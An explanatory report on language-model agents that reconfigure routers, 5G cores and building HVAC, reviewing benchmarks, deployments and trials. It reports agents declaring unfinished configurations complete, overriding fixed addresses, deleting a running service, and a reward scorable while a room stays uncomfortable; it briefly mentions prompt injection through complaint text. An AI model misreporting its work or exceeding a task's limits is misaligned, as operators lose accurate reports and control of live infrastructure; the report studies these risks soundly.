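# Risks of Letting Language Models Reconfigure Networks and Physical Infrastructure

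## How networks, buildings and plants are controlled

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, calls tools and reads the results over several steps. Researchers and companies are now connecting such agents to the tools that engineers use to reconfigure computer networks, the heating and cooling of buildings, factory controllers and power grids. A wrong command can cut off a network or move a valve. The harm depends on the quality of the model, the agent's permissions and any safeguards between its commands and the equipment. These permissions and safeguards are easier to understand with some knowledge of how the equipment works without AI.

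Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment, as distinct from the information technology (IT) of offices and data centres. A cyber-physical system is one in which computers sense and change a physical process. Ordinary computer networks control only the path of data, so they are not OT. But plants and buildings rely on networks to carry their commands, and developers are building much the same kind of agent for networks as for physical equipment.

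### How a router's configuration sets the path of traffic

Data crosses a network in packets. A router looks up each packet's destination in a table, which lists the neighbour to send it to next. Network engineers usually control this table indirectly, by writing a configuration, a list of settings that specifies the router's connections, the neighbours it exchanges routes with, the routes it should prefer and the traffic it should block. The router computes its table from the configuration and the routes its neighbours announce. Separately run networks, such as two internet providers, exchange these announcements using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP).

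*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents for running networks and cloud services, describes a network as a graph whose points are routers. For a given kind of traffic, the tables assign each router a next hop. A packet follows these hops from its source until it arrives, a router drops it, or it returns to a router it has already visited and loops. The path therefore depends on all the tables together. An engineer who edits one line on one router may change the path of traffic that enters the network far away, and the edited router's own file will not show this effect.

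Routers do not all apply a change at the same moment. Bilal and colleagues point out that even when the final configuration is correct, the network can pass through unsafe intermediate states, in which packets loop or are lost because some routers follow the new rules and others the old. Configuration errors can cause large outages even when no language model is involved. *NetArena* (2025), a benchmark for network agents, cites Meta's outage of October 2021, when faulty configuration changes to backbone routers disrupted communication between the company's data centres and took its services down worldwide.

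### Setpoints, sensors and actuators

Physical equipment runs on control loops. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the parts in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical quantity and sends the value to a controller, which compares it with a setpoint, the target value, and computes a command. An actuator, such as a valve, motor, damper or breaker, carries out the command. The process responds, the sensor measures again, and the loop repeats.

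In an office building, the quantity may be air temperature. If the setpoint is 21°C and the room warms to 23°C, the building controller signals a variable-air-volume box, a duct unit that regulates how much air enters the room, to let in more cool air. It reduces the flow as the temperature falls. A facilities manager who wants a cooler room only has to change the setpoint, and the controller works out how far to open the damper. NIST also describes cascades in which one loop supplies the setpoint for the next, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. A mistaken setpoint near the top of a cascade can therefore affect equipment that the person who entered it did not have in mind.

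Factories, waterworks and power stations use programmable logic controllers (PLCs), industrial computers that control equipment by repeating a fixed cycle called a scan. *PLCBench* (2026), a test of whether agents with access to a PLC can cause lasting physical effects, describes the steps in each scan. The PLC reads sensor values, evaluates its control logic using those values, stored state and the operators' settings, and sends new commands to the actuators. Because the PLC uses the settings in every scan, a changed setting keeps affecting its commands until somebody changes it back.

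Programs on other computers can control the process by reading and writing the PLC's variables over the network. The same pump command may be a named symbol on one manufacturer's PLC and a numbered register on another. Writing to the wrong register may send a command to the wrong machine.

A plant or utility has many such controllers, and supervisory systems oversee them. A distributed control system (DCS) coordinates the controllers on one site, such as a refinery. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system does the same for equipment spread over a wide area, such as a pipeline. In one of NIST's examples, the SCADA control centre polls its field devices at a set interval, such as 5 or 60 seconds, and sends them new setpoints as required. Operators monitor and adjust these systems on screens called human-machine interfaces.

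Where a process could injure people, plants often add a safety instrumented system with its own sensors, logic and actuators. When a measurement crosses a preset threshold, the system brings the process to a safe state, where the danger is acceptably low, for example by closing a fuel valve. Designers have traditionally kept this system separate from the ordinary control system so that a failure in one does not disable the other, though some newer products let the two communicate. Ordinary controllers may also contain interlocks, which are rules that block an action while a specified condition is unsafe, regardless of who or what sends the command.

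### The Purdue model

Engineers commonly arrange these parts in layers, from physical equipment up to office computers, and call the arrangement the Purdue model. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies, lists established and potential uses of AI at each layer.

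| Level | What sits there | Example uses of AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models in some modern controllers, for example to detect anomalies |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA, DCS, operator screens | Predictive models that warn of equipment faults |
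| 3: site-wide supervisory | Production management systems, databases of past measurements | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Office and business IT | Language models and agents for business workflows, analysis of plant data |

Language models typically sit at the top, several layers above the physical equipment. This separation helps only if traffic cannot skip layers. NIST advises plants to set their firewalls to permit connections only between adjacent levels, so that a level 4 machine cannot communicate directly with anything at level 2, 1 or 0. Under that rule, if an agent on the business network proposes to run a cooling loop two degrees warmer, the request goes to a site-wide system at level 3 and then to a supervisory server at level 2. The server writes the setpoint into a controller at level 1, and the controller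 moves a valve at level 0. Each handover is a chance to check or refuse the value, and a tool that connects the agent directly to the controller removes those chances.

CISA goes further and encourages plants to push data out to AI systems instead of granting them persistent access to the OT network. This works for an agent that only gives advice, but an agent that acts on the plant needs some access to the network. CISA advises limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop. It also says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

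### The autonomy ladder

An agent in this arrangement can read, advise, draft a change, execute a change that somebody has approved, or run a closed loop without asking for approval. Bilal and colleagues arrange these roles into ordered levels. They define each level, regardless of the model's name or size, by the tools the agent can read with, the tools it can write with, and the gates that no write may bypass, such as policy checks, human approval or a trial on a small part of the network.

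Take a simple request: "Traffic from the branch office to the payroll server is slow. Please sort it out."

| Rung | Tools | Main gates and limits | What happens to the request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copilot | Search, retrieval and summary | Source citations, redaction, rate limits | The agent finds recent change records and delay measurements for the route and summarises them |
| Analyst | The same, plus diagnostic queries | Stop rules, escalation to a person, no unsupervised writes | The agent tests several explanations and reports that a new routing preference sends the traffic over a congested link |
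| Planner-executor | The same, plus drafting changes and a limited set of approved actions | Policy and network checks, approval, staged rollout, a plan for undoing the change | The agent drafts a corrected preference and, once the gates allow it, applies the change to one router first |
| Closed loop | Continuous reading and execution within a narrow range of actions | Preset limits, constant monitoring, automatic reversal, periodic audits | Nobody needs to ask. The agent detects the delay, moves the traffic and reverses the move if the delay persists |

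Bilal and colleagues split the write tools on the third rung into tools that propose a configuration and tools that execute it, because an agent that can only draft a configuration cannot change a router. They place the shift from advice to operational autonomy at the point where an agent first has a tool that executes. They wrote the ladder for networks and cloud services, but it also fits buildings and plants fairly well, where the executing tool writes a setpoint or a PLC variable.

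Advice can also cause harm, because an operator who trusts a wrong diagnosis may make the damaging change by hand. CISA warns that reliance on AI can erode operators' attention and manual skills. But a person still has to make the change, and may notice the mistake first.

*Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) instead ranks industrial agents in five levels by what they can accomplish, from assisting with tools, through completing defined tasks, to improving their own skills from long experience. This ranking is reasonable for comparing products but is a poor guide to risk, because whether an agent can open a valve depends on whether it has write access, not on how capable it is.

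Most of the systems in the research literature operate at the lower levels of autonomy. Bilal and colleagues, whose search ran to 28 August 2026, found 13 operational systems with direct evidence of a language model working on networks or IT services: one copilot, seven analysts and five planner-executors. Four of the five planner-executors ran only in controlled settings such as testbeds. None of the 13 systems demonstrated broad closed-loop control with independent assurance. Bilal and colleagues note that some companies describe the agents they run only in product documents or not at all, so the count reflects published evidence and may understate what is in use.

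### How language models differ from earlier automation

Automatic control and the use of learning in it are both much older than language models. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) traces the shared history of control and AI to the cybernetics of the 1940s, and dates the first work on reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, to the 1960s. Plants have used statistical models and machine learning for many years to forecast demand, optimise production and detect faults.

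An optimiser of this older kind takes a fixed list of numbers, such as temperatures and energy prices, and searches for the settings that best meet a goal its engineers wrote down. A learned controller replaces some hand-written formulas with one fitted to data. Either can be badly wrong, but its inputs and outputs are usually known quantities with known ranges. A language-model agent takes in text as well as numbers, including manuals, tickets and a manager's loosely worded request, and can produce any command its tools accept. Xia (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, contrasts the traditional automaton, which follows predefined rules in a predictable environment, with a system that interprets its situation and adapts to conditions its designers did not list. This flexibility is what makes agents attractive, but it also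 means that a misread dashboard or an ambiguous manual can now lead to a change in live equipment.

Language models are also too slow for fast control loops, which may need an answer in under a millisecond. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, therefore treat the model as a supervisor above a conventional controller. Every few seconds or minutes, the model receives measurements, logs and a task description and returns parameters, such as a setpoint or an operating limit. The controller uses those parameters to keep the process steady until the next call. If a call fails, the controller keeps using the old values.

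Du and Chan then examine how the model's errors affect the control loop. The same prompt can yield different answers, and an answer may be plausible but wrong. The returned parameter is θ = θ* + δ, where θ* is the value an ideal supervisor would choose and δ is the model's error. If the controller's command never changes by more than L units for each unit of change in the parameter, the error disturbs the command by at most L × |δ|. For example, if L is 5 percentage points of damper opening per degree, a setpoint 2 degrees off shifts the damper by at most 10 percentage points. Control engineers have well-developed methods for keeping a loop stable under a disturbance of known size.

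This result is helpful but narrow. The bound on δ is an assumption about probabilities, so δ is not guaranteed to be small, and large errors may be fairly common. Du and Chan call their stability argument a design template, not a theorem. A stable system can also have the wrong setpoint. If somebody enters the wrong target, a freezer store can hold a steady +4°C while the food thaws. The argument also assumes a fixed control law with a few adjustable parameters, so it has little bearing on an agent that can rewrite the PLC's logic.

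### Why operators want agents

The case for agents begins with how hard the work is for engineers today. The evidence an engineer needs during a network fault is scattered across logs, dashboards, tickets and written procedures, often under inconsistent names. Bilal and colleagues observe that the number of systems to consult, the pace of change and the volume of alerts have all grown. Much of the job is searching and cross-checking, and much of the material is prose, which language models handle well. Xia describes a similar burden in factories. When products or resources change, engineers must reconfigure rule-based systems by hand across machines with different data formats, and the expertise to do this is scarce and expensive.

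Human error contributes to most outages of digital infrastructure, according to Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2026* (2026). The most common form is failure to follow established procedures, Uptime Institute (2026) said when it announced the findings. Misconfiguration is a major cause of internet outages (*Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, 2026). *MORPHEUS* (2025), a review of human factors in security, lists fatigue and poor error messages as contributing factors. It also cites research that traced several BGP incidents to operators who did not adequately understand what their configuration meant. Software that checks configurations has helped, but *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (2026) warns that it does not solve every problem and describes language models as promising where human reasoning is the bottleneck.

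None of this shows that an agent would make fewer mistakes than a tired engineer. Uptime Institute adds that more automation can bring different classes of problems, even though following a written procedure exactly seems well suited to software. *NetConfArena* (2026), another benchmark for network agents, judges that few operators would let a language-model agent configure a production network directly.

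## Agents that change network configurations

An engineer changing a network's configuration usually reads the current settings, enters a few commands, checks what the routers now do, and corrects whatever went wrong. A language-model agent with write access follows the same loop. *NetConfArena*, a benchmark from Tsinghua University, includes the full log of one such run, in which the agent makes several mistakes before reaching a correct result.

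### One change, from request to result

The run took place in an emulated network, where real router software runs on a server and carries no customers' traffic. Four routers, named Core, Aria, Eason and Brick, form a ring in that order. Three blocks of addresses, A, B and C, sit behind Core, and the operator set a goal for each. All traffic for A should enter Core over the link from Brick. Brick should send its traffic for B through Eason and Aria instead of directly to Core. Aria and Brick should be able to reach C, but Eason should not.

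The routers use an old and simple protocol called RIP. Each router sends its neighbours its hop count to each block, and forwards traffic for a block to the neighbour with the lowest count. A count of 16 means the block is unreachable. An engineer can steer traffic by configuring a router to add hops to the count for a chosen block in the updates it sends or receives on a chosen link.

The agent has five possible actions: read a running configuration, apply commands, run a diagnostic command, wait, or submit the work as finished. It takes one action per turn, for at most 20 turns, and sees the result of each action before choosing the next.

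The agent first reads the configuration of all four routers. Core does not yet announce A, B or C to its neighbours, so the agent adds commands to do so. Next it drafts a rule for Core to add 5 hops to A's count in updates to Aria, which will push Aria's traffic round the other side of the ring. Core rejects the command because the agent entered it in the wrong configuration mode. The agent works this out from the error message and re-enters the rule in the right one. In the same turn it gives Brick a similar rule for B.

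The next mistake produces no error message. To hide C from Eason, the agent has Core add 16 hops to C's count in its updates to Aria. Core keeps only one such rule for each link and direction, so the new rule replaces the rule for A. The agent waits 30 seconds for the routers to exchange updates and then checks their routes. Aria still sends traffic for A straight to Core. Eason still reaches C through Brick, while Aria, which the agent did not mean to cut off, has no route to C.

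The agent reads Core's configuration again, sees that the rule for A is missing, and restores it. After one more rejected command, it puts the rule for C on both of Eason's own links. It waits, checks the routes again, and sends test packets to C from three routers. Aria and Brick get five replies out of five, and Eason gets none. The agent submits on turn 19, and the network passes every test.

The rejected commands did no harm. The valid but wrong command was more serious, and only the agent's own diagnostic checks revealed it. On a live network, everyone behind Aria would have lost access to C for half a minute or more while the agent waited. *NetConfArena* does not penalize the agent for this outage, because it tests only the final state of the network.

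### Keeping the agent away from the devices

Instead of typing commands into devices, an agent can edit a database of desired settings, which conventional software then copies into the network. Veronese, Zhang and colleagues, at the French telecom operator Orange and Université Paris-Saclay, describe a prototype that works this way in *AICOM* (2026). The prototype configures the core of a 5G network, the programs that register phones, set up their data sessions and store subscriber records.

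A request passes through four stages. A language model interprets the operator's wording. A controller fetches the current state of the network and checks for conflicts. A workflow writes the new settings into the database. Finally, monitoring software detects the difference and updates the programs in the core.

In a testbed, Veronese and colleagues compared three ways of carrying out the third stage. The task was to update a data network name, the label that identifies which outside network a phone should join. They ran each method 100 times with Gemini 2.0 Flash. An agent without instructions never completed the change, although on average it configured 44% of the affected programs correctly. A fixed workflow and an agent with written instructions both succeeded every time. The workflow took 58 seconds and cost $0.003 per change, while the agent took 81 seconds and cost $0.005.

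The agent without instructions did worse than the 0% suggests, because on a live network a change that reaches only 44% of the programs can leave the rest with settings that no longer match. The other two results make it unclear why anybody would use an agent for this task, since instructions good enough to bring the agent to 100% are already most of a script, and the script is faster and cheaper. Veronese and colleagues take a similar view, and their design uses an agent only when fixed logic cannot resolve an ambiguous or novel request.

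They also tested how the wording of a request affects the result. The requests were to create a network slice, a logically separate 5G network for one kind of customer, and were written in ten styles, from terse commands to rambling or uncertain questions. This test went no further than the database, so no program in the core changed.

| Model | Correct configuration | Asked for more information | Wrong output |
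| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.3% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.3% | 30.2% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3 (7B) | 67.3% | 3.3% | 29.4% |

Gemini and Llama had similar success rates, but they failed differently. When Gemini failed, it nearly always asked a question, whereas Llama nearly always produced a bad configuration. Veronese and colleagues note that operators prefer no change to a wrong one, and they expect Gemini's success rate to exceed 96% once administrators answer its questions. Even with this caution, Gemini was not clearly safer than Qwen3, because the two produced wrong output about equally often.

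In a final experiment, the system tried to learn to create slices by trial and error, with up to ten attempts and a checker that identified its mistakes. It reached a correct configuration in 70% of the trials. The checker was assumed to know every rule for a valid slice, which Veronese and colleagues admit is idealised.

*IntAgent* (2026) is a simpler 5G prototype. The operator types a request into a web page, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model calls tools that configure the network.

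### What network operators run

A very large network may undergo thousands of configuration changes a day, on devices from dozens of vendors, according to *A Reliable Network Management Workflow System at Scale*, from a Max Planck Institute for Informatics project with Meta. At that rate, an agent that got 1% of changes wrong would make tens of mistakes a day. This may be part of why operators have mostly used language models to find faults.

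Alibaba Cloud's BiAn is the best documented of these systems, and it only diagnoses failures. *Towards LLM-Based Failure Localization in Production-Scale Networks* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2025), written mostly by Alibaba staff, describes how it works. When an incident occurs, the existing monitoring system picks out a few suspect devices. BiAn's models summarise each device's alerts and analyse them using procedures operators have developed over the years, then factor in the network's layout and the order of events. BiAn produces a ranked list of suspects with explanations, and an operator decides what to do. The company reports that, after ten months of use, operators find the root cause 20.5% faster, and 55.2% faster in high-risk incidents.

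Alibaba's network repairs many faults automatically, using fixed rules. In a typical week the rules clear 2,377 anomalies, and operators handle the 202 that the rules cannot, with help from BiAn, a language model tool. Giving write access to the rules but not to the model seems sensible, because the model is used for unusual cases, where nobody has worked out a safe response in advance.

ByteDance's NetAssistant also makes no changes to the network. According to BiAn's developers, it recognises what kind of diagnosis an engineer is asking for and runs a predefined workflow. The engineer still has to investigate the fault.

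Meta's Confucius handles a wider range of tasks. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Intent-Driven Network Management with Multi-Agent LLMs* that it has been running for two years and supports more than 60 applications, though this is again largely a company's account of its own system. Confucius breaks a management task into a graph of steps and calls Meta's existing tools to carry them out. It gives developers standard ways to involve a person and relies on Meta's existing validation methods for critical operations. The count does not separate applications that answer questions from those that change devices, so it is weak evidence that Meta lets agents reconfigure its network unattended.

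Cisco and the Swiss operator Swisscom have tried using agents to test network changes. *Driving autonomous network operations* (Carofiglio, d'Souza and colleagues, 2025) is the two companies' own account and is partly promotional. Swisscom had suffered an outage after a routine change meant to improve routing. Engineers had left out one route metric, which caused packets to loop, and the company's physical test lab had missed the problem.

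In a four-month trial, Cisco replayed that change in a digital twin, a simulation built from Swisscom's production data. An engineer submitted a request in plain language. One agent worked out which devices and services depended on the two routers, another wrote tests for the risks, and a third ran the tests in the twin, the only network the agents wrote to. The original change failed. A corrected version passed, and the system attached the results to the change ticket with a recommendation for the engineers.

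Catching this fault before it reached customers would have been valuable, but Cisco designed the trial around a failure that was already well understood. Replaying one outage cannot show how often the agents would miss an unfamiliar fault or flag a harmless change.

The most dramatic figures come from China Mobile, in *How multi-agent AI is transforming network fault repair*. This too is the industry's own account, since its publisher, TM Forum, is a telecom industry association. The time to locate a fibre break fell from two hours to two minutes, and the time to restore a batch of 100 services from two hours to twenty minutes. Restoring a service usually means moving it to another path, so some part of this system probably changes the network's configuration. It is unclear from these times whether a language model chooses the path or whether an engineer approves it.

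rConfig's *The Network AI Maturity Model for Enterprise and MSP Networks* describes a cautious approach, with four stages for the company's AI product, Iris, that run from read-only to autonomous operation. rConfig places today's product at the first stage.

| System | Source of the account | What it does | Does it write to a production network? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BiAn (Alibaba) | The company and university researchers | Diagnoses | No |
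| NetAssistant (ByteDance) | BiAn's developers | Diagnoses | No |
| Confucius (Meta) | The company and university researchers | Runs management workflows | Unclear |
| Cisco's validator (Swisscom) | Vendor and customer | Tests changes and makes recommendations | No |
| Fault repair (China Mobile) | Industry association | Locates faults, helps restore services | Probably in part |
| Iris (rConfig) | Vendor | Reads and explains | No |
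| *AICOM* (Orange) | The company and university researchers | Writes configurations | No, testbed only |

This fits the pattern that Bilal and colleagues found in the research literature. Operators intend to go further. The telecom industry grades autonomy from level 0 (manual) to level 5 (fully autonomous), and IETF's *Network Management Agent Concept* (2026), a draft for discussion among internet engineers, puts current operators at level 2 or 3. According to Veronese and colleagues, Orange is aiming for level 4 by 2025–2027, where the network makes, checks and carries out most operational decisions with minimal human involvement. Cui, Xing and Zhang (2026) are more cautious in *A Framework for LLM Agent-Assisted Network Management with Human-in-the-Loop*, and want every recommendation from a model to be validated, reviewed and audited before it reaches a live network.

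### How often agents get a change right

Outsiders cannot easily check the operators' results. *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) notes that the developers of BiAn, Confucius and NetAssistant evaluated them in closed settings, without public datasets. Public benchmarks fill part of this gap, and *NetConfArena* is the most realistic of them for configuration changes. An earlier paper for internet engineers by some of the same researchers, *A Framework to Evaluate LLM Agents for Network Configuration* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2025), proposes a common way to run such tests.

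*NetConfArena* draws its 96 task templates from worked examples in vendor manuals, public tutorials and lab exercises. A language model turned each example into a task with a request, a starting configuration and a set of tests. People reviewed the tasks, and the researchers ran a reference solution in the emulator to confirm that a correct configuration passes. Three quarters of the templates concern BGP or MPLS, a technique that forwards packets by short labels instead of full addresses.

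Each template yields five tasks that differ in details such as addresses and router names, which makes 480 tasks. The researchers ran four models on all of them, with and without extended reasoning before each action, for a total of 3,840 runs. Agents never see the tests, which run diagnostic commands on the finished network and compare the output with fixed conditions.

| Model | Extended reasoning | Average test score | Tasks fully passed | Erroneous submissions | Runs that hit the turn limit |
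| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 0.337 | 4.6% | 12.1% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 0.457 | 9.4% | 46.0% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 0.656 | 23.3% | 37.3% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 0.728 | 42.1% | 40.0% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Off | 0.914 | 65.6% | 14.8% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | On | 0.933 | 79.4% | 7.9% | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Off | 0.961 | 85.2% | 3.3% | 23.5% |
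| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | On | 0.862 | 73.8% | 9.8% | 13.1% |

The test score gives partial credit, while the pass rate counts only tasks on which the agent's network passes every test. A network that passes six of a task's seven tests scores 0.86 on that task but still fails it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro can therefore average 0.961 and still fail 14.8% of its tasks, or about 71 of the 480. On those 71, its networks passed roughly three quarters of the tests on average.

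The pass rate is the more useful number for an operator. A network that announces all the right routes but prefers the wrong link still misroutes traffic, and this may be harder to diagnose than an outright failure.

An erroneous submission is a run in which the agent tries to configure the network, declares the task finished, and fails at least one test. This is the most worrying outcome because a person who relies on the agent's report would close the ticket. Of the runs submitted as finished, about 1 in 23 was wrong for DeepSeek-V4-Pro without extended reasoning, and about 5 in 6 were wrong for Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also made the opposite error in about 12% of its runs, reaching a correct configuration but running out of turns before submitting it.

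The stronger agents checked their work more. The DeepSeek models spent 52–59% of their actions on diagnostic commands, not counting submissions and configuration reads, while Qwen3-8B spent a far larger share on changing settings. When the models ran without extended reasoning, devices rejected 45.5% of Qwen3-8B's commands and only 2.0% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's.

Success on one task was not a very reliable predictor of success on the next. For the median model setting, 57% of the variation in scores was between tasks from the same template, which are the same except for details such as names and addresses. The researchers cannot say how much of this variation comes from those details and how much from randomness in the model. Either way, one correct change is weaker evidence than it might seem that an agent will get similar changes right.

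### Four ways to fail

The researchers read through failed runs and sorted the causes into four categories. The most obvious is a knowledge deficiency. One agent, asked to summarise routes in RIP, used a workaround that belongs to two other protocols, BGP and OSPF. The summary never appeared, and the extra commands disturbed RIP settings that the task required.

The researchers call another pattern unproductive hesitation. An agent setting up BGP sessions kept checking the state of its neighbours and the routes they announced, and never finished the setup. This delay only wastes turns in an emulator, but it could do damage during an outage or when a change is half applied.

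The table shows that DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse with extended reasoning, because it gave up on some tasks too early. The interface permits one action per turn. With extended reasoning on, the model sometimes wrote several actions at once, received an error, and submitted the task without trying again. In 7.9% of its runs, it submitted without attempting any configuration. Other models solved some of the same tasks, so the tasks were not too hard. A better interface might prevent much of this problem.

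The remaining category, specification deviation, looks the most dangerous for a live network. In these cases, the agent changes something the task had fixed. In one run, the task specified the addresses for the links between routers, and the agent replaced them with its own scheme. The resulting configuration was internally consistent, and a reviewer who read it without the request might well have approved it. But in a production network, other routers, firewalls and monitoring tools may depend on the old addresses. The researchers suggest that the software around the model should check each proposed command against such fixed values before it runs.

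### What the tests leave out

A configuration can pass every test in *NetConfArena* and still be unsafe, because the tests check for unwanted behaviour only where the request explicitly forbids it. Suppose an operator asks an agent to make a router learn certain routes from one provider. The tests confirm that the routes arrive. If the agent's configuration also passes those routes on to a second provider, it could draw in traffic that the network was never meant to carry, but the agent still gets full marks unless the request ruled this out. The researchers acknowledge that a passing configuration may leak routes or break connections outside the task, and they plan to broaden the tests with formal verification tools.

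Operators rarely list everything a change must not do. They may ask for a change to the payroll server without saying that the warehouse must stay connected, but a good engineer would understand this without being told.

The tasks are also easier than production work. The networks are small, and each uses equipment from a single vendor. No task starts from old settings that conflict with the request, and none requires the agent to undo a change. The tests do not cover congestion, delay or faults that last only while routes are settling. They also do not include conventional configuration software as a baseline, so the scores cannot show whether an agent is better than the tools operators already have.

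### Safety during a change and diagnosis before it

*NetArena* covers one of these gaps by testing safety after every step as well as checking the final result. It has three kinds of task: planning data-centre capacity, repairing broken routes, and correcting the rules that govern which cloud services may communicate. In the routing tasks, a step counts as safe if it improves the network without introducing a new fault. Under this rule, the agent in the four-router ring would probably have failed when it cut Aria off from C, even though it later fixed the problem.

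Five agents, built on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, completed 24% of tasks correctly on average in the large-scale tests, and the best stayed below 60%. One agent assigned wrong addresses and broke working connections. Another deleted a running service. Agents built on GPT-4o tended to apply unsafe fixes to the cloud services, while others often did nothing even when a safe fix existed. *NetArena* cautions that success in an emulator does not mean an agent is ready for deployment. *NetConfArena* adds that *NetArena*'s routing tasks involve a single router and ordinary Linux commands, whereas a real operator would face several routers and a vendor's own command language.

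NIKA, a benchmark by Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues, tests whether agents can diagnose network faults, which they must do before repairing them. It contains 640 incidents based on 54 kinds of fault, in emulated campus, data-centre and internet-provider networks, and gives agents more than 30 monitoring and diagnostic tools. An agent must detect a fault, locate the faulty component and name the cause. In tests of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS, the larger models were better at detecting faults but still struggled to locate or explain them. An agent with write access that detects a fault but can't locate it may well reconfigure a healthy device.

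BiAn looks much better, having identified the faulty device in 95.5% of 357 incidents at Alibaba. But it starts from a short list of suspected devices and follows procedures written for one company's network, so the figures are weak evidence of which models are better at diagnosis. They do suggest that an agent benefits greatly from a narrow question and good local instructions, as the *AICOM* agent did.

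These scores are becoming outdated. The newest models in the three benchmarks are the DeepSeek-V4 models, which appeared in April 2026, and those in *NetArena* are older. The pass rate in *NetConfArena* rose from 4.6% in the weakest setting to 85.2% in the strongest, so the best current models would very likely score higher. Higher scores would mean fewer failed tasks, but would not rule out side effects that the tests do not check for.

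## Agents that adjust building controls

Heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) is a fairly low-risk system on which to test a language model, because the building's own controllers carry out each new setpoint. Even so, nearly all the published experiments took place in simulators.

### From complaints and weather to a setpoint

*Office-in-the-Loop* (Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented trial in a real building. One winter, GPT-4 chose the settings for seven HVAC units in a 322 m² office in Yokohama, where about 19 people were present on an average day. Every two hours during the working day, software collected the temperature and setpoint of each area, the outdoor temperature, the sunlight, and workers' votes on a scale from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot). It also estimated each unit's electricity use from the gap between setpoint and room temperature.

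The software put all this in a prompt, along with earlier settings and their results, and asked GPT-4 for a new setpoint for each unit. GPT-4 could also switch a unit off. In one area, it set the unit to 20°C after a vote of −1. When the next vote was 0, it turned the unit off, and the area stayed comfortable.

GPT-4's answers to the same prompt varied, so the software sent the prompt ten times and kept the most common setting. People then checked the settings and entered them on the thermostats by hand. Because GPT-4 had no write access, the trial tested its advice but not direct control of the thermostats.

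An electricity tariff could go into the prompt in the same way, as a list of hourly prices. An agent might then cool a building before an afternoon of high prices. The main experiments so far have measured energy use, not its cost, so they provide little evidence of how well this would work.

Unlike a conventional controller, a language model can also read a written complaint, such as "the meeting room is stuffy after lunch". This exposes it to prompt injection, in which an agent follows text in its data as if it were an instruction. Researchers have hijacked home assistants this way.

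### Early results in a simulator

Much of this work builds on a Microsoft experiment by Song, Zhang and colleagues (2023), reported in *Pre-Trained Large Language Models for Industrial Control*. GPT-4 set the heating or cooling valve of each room in a simulated office for ten days. It had no training on the building and saw only its four most recent actions and their results.

GPT-4 earned an average reward of 1.23, compared with 1.21 for a reinforcement-learning controller trained for 100 million steps and −26.72 for random valve settings. Model-predictive control, which forecasts a building's response and searches for the best settings, earned 1.35, but Song and colleagues gave it the true future outdoor temperatures.

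The reward combines energy and comfort in one number:

(1 − average valve opening) + α × (1 − Σ(tᵢ − 22)² / 22n)

Here tᵢ is the temperature of room i, n is the number of rooms, and α is the weight on comfort. If α is 1 and the building has ten rooms, leaving one room 4°C too warm lowers the reward by 16/220, or about 0.07. Closing every valve by another 7 percentage points would offset this, so a controller can get a good reward while one room stays uncomfortable.

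Sawada and colleagues found a more basic problem when they gave GPT-4 the same reward and four imaginary rooms to cool to 22°C. GPT-4 requested more cooling for a room at 19°C than for one at 23°C, and it ranked the rooms consistently in only about 30% of the trials. This kind of error does less harm when the model chooses a setpoint than when it controls a valve, because a thermostat told to cool a 19°C room to 22°C does nothing.

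### What the Yokohama trial found

The office used 47.92% less electricity under GPT-4's settings than under its normal settings. Comfort, measured by how far the votes were from 0, improved by 26.36%. A version that also used a map of temperatures and workers' positions saved only 34.97% of electricity, with about the same gain in comfort.

These savings are real, but much of them probably comes from comparison with a weak baseline, in which the units ran in automatic mode at a constant 23°C. In winter, any controller that lowers the setpoint and turns off units when people are comfortable will save energy. Sawada and colleagues adjusted for outdoor temperature and occupancy, but they did not compare GPT-4 with a simple rule such as a fixed 20°C. They also cite a two-month trial in another office where model-predictive control cut HVAC energy use by 40% without a language model.

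### Newer models against stronger baselines

Shioda, Terashima and Nagai (2026), in *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model*, used a harder test. Every five minutes, a model chose settings for four room dampers, the outdoor-air damper, the chilled-water valve and the fan in a simulated four-zone system. The test covered five summer working days with Tokyo weather. The baseline was a set of rules adapted from Guideline 36, an industry standard for efficient HVAC control.

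| Controller | Electricity compared with baseline | Time at 25–27°C | Time at or below 1,000 ppm CO₂ | Highest CO₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guideline 36 rules | – | 90.1% | 97.3% | 1,083 ppm |
| Reinforcement learning | −4.5% | 97.6% | 99.98% | 1,007 ppm |
| GPT-5 (first of three runs) | −6.9% | 97.4% | 95.0% | 1,033 ppm |
| gpt-oss-20b | +5.6% | 83.0% | 88.2% | 1,201 ppm |

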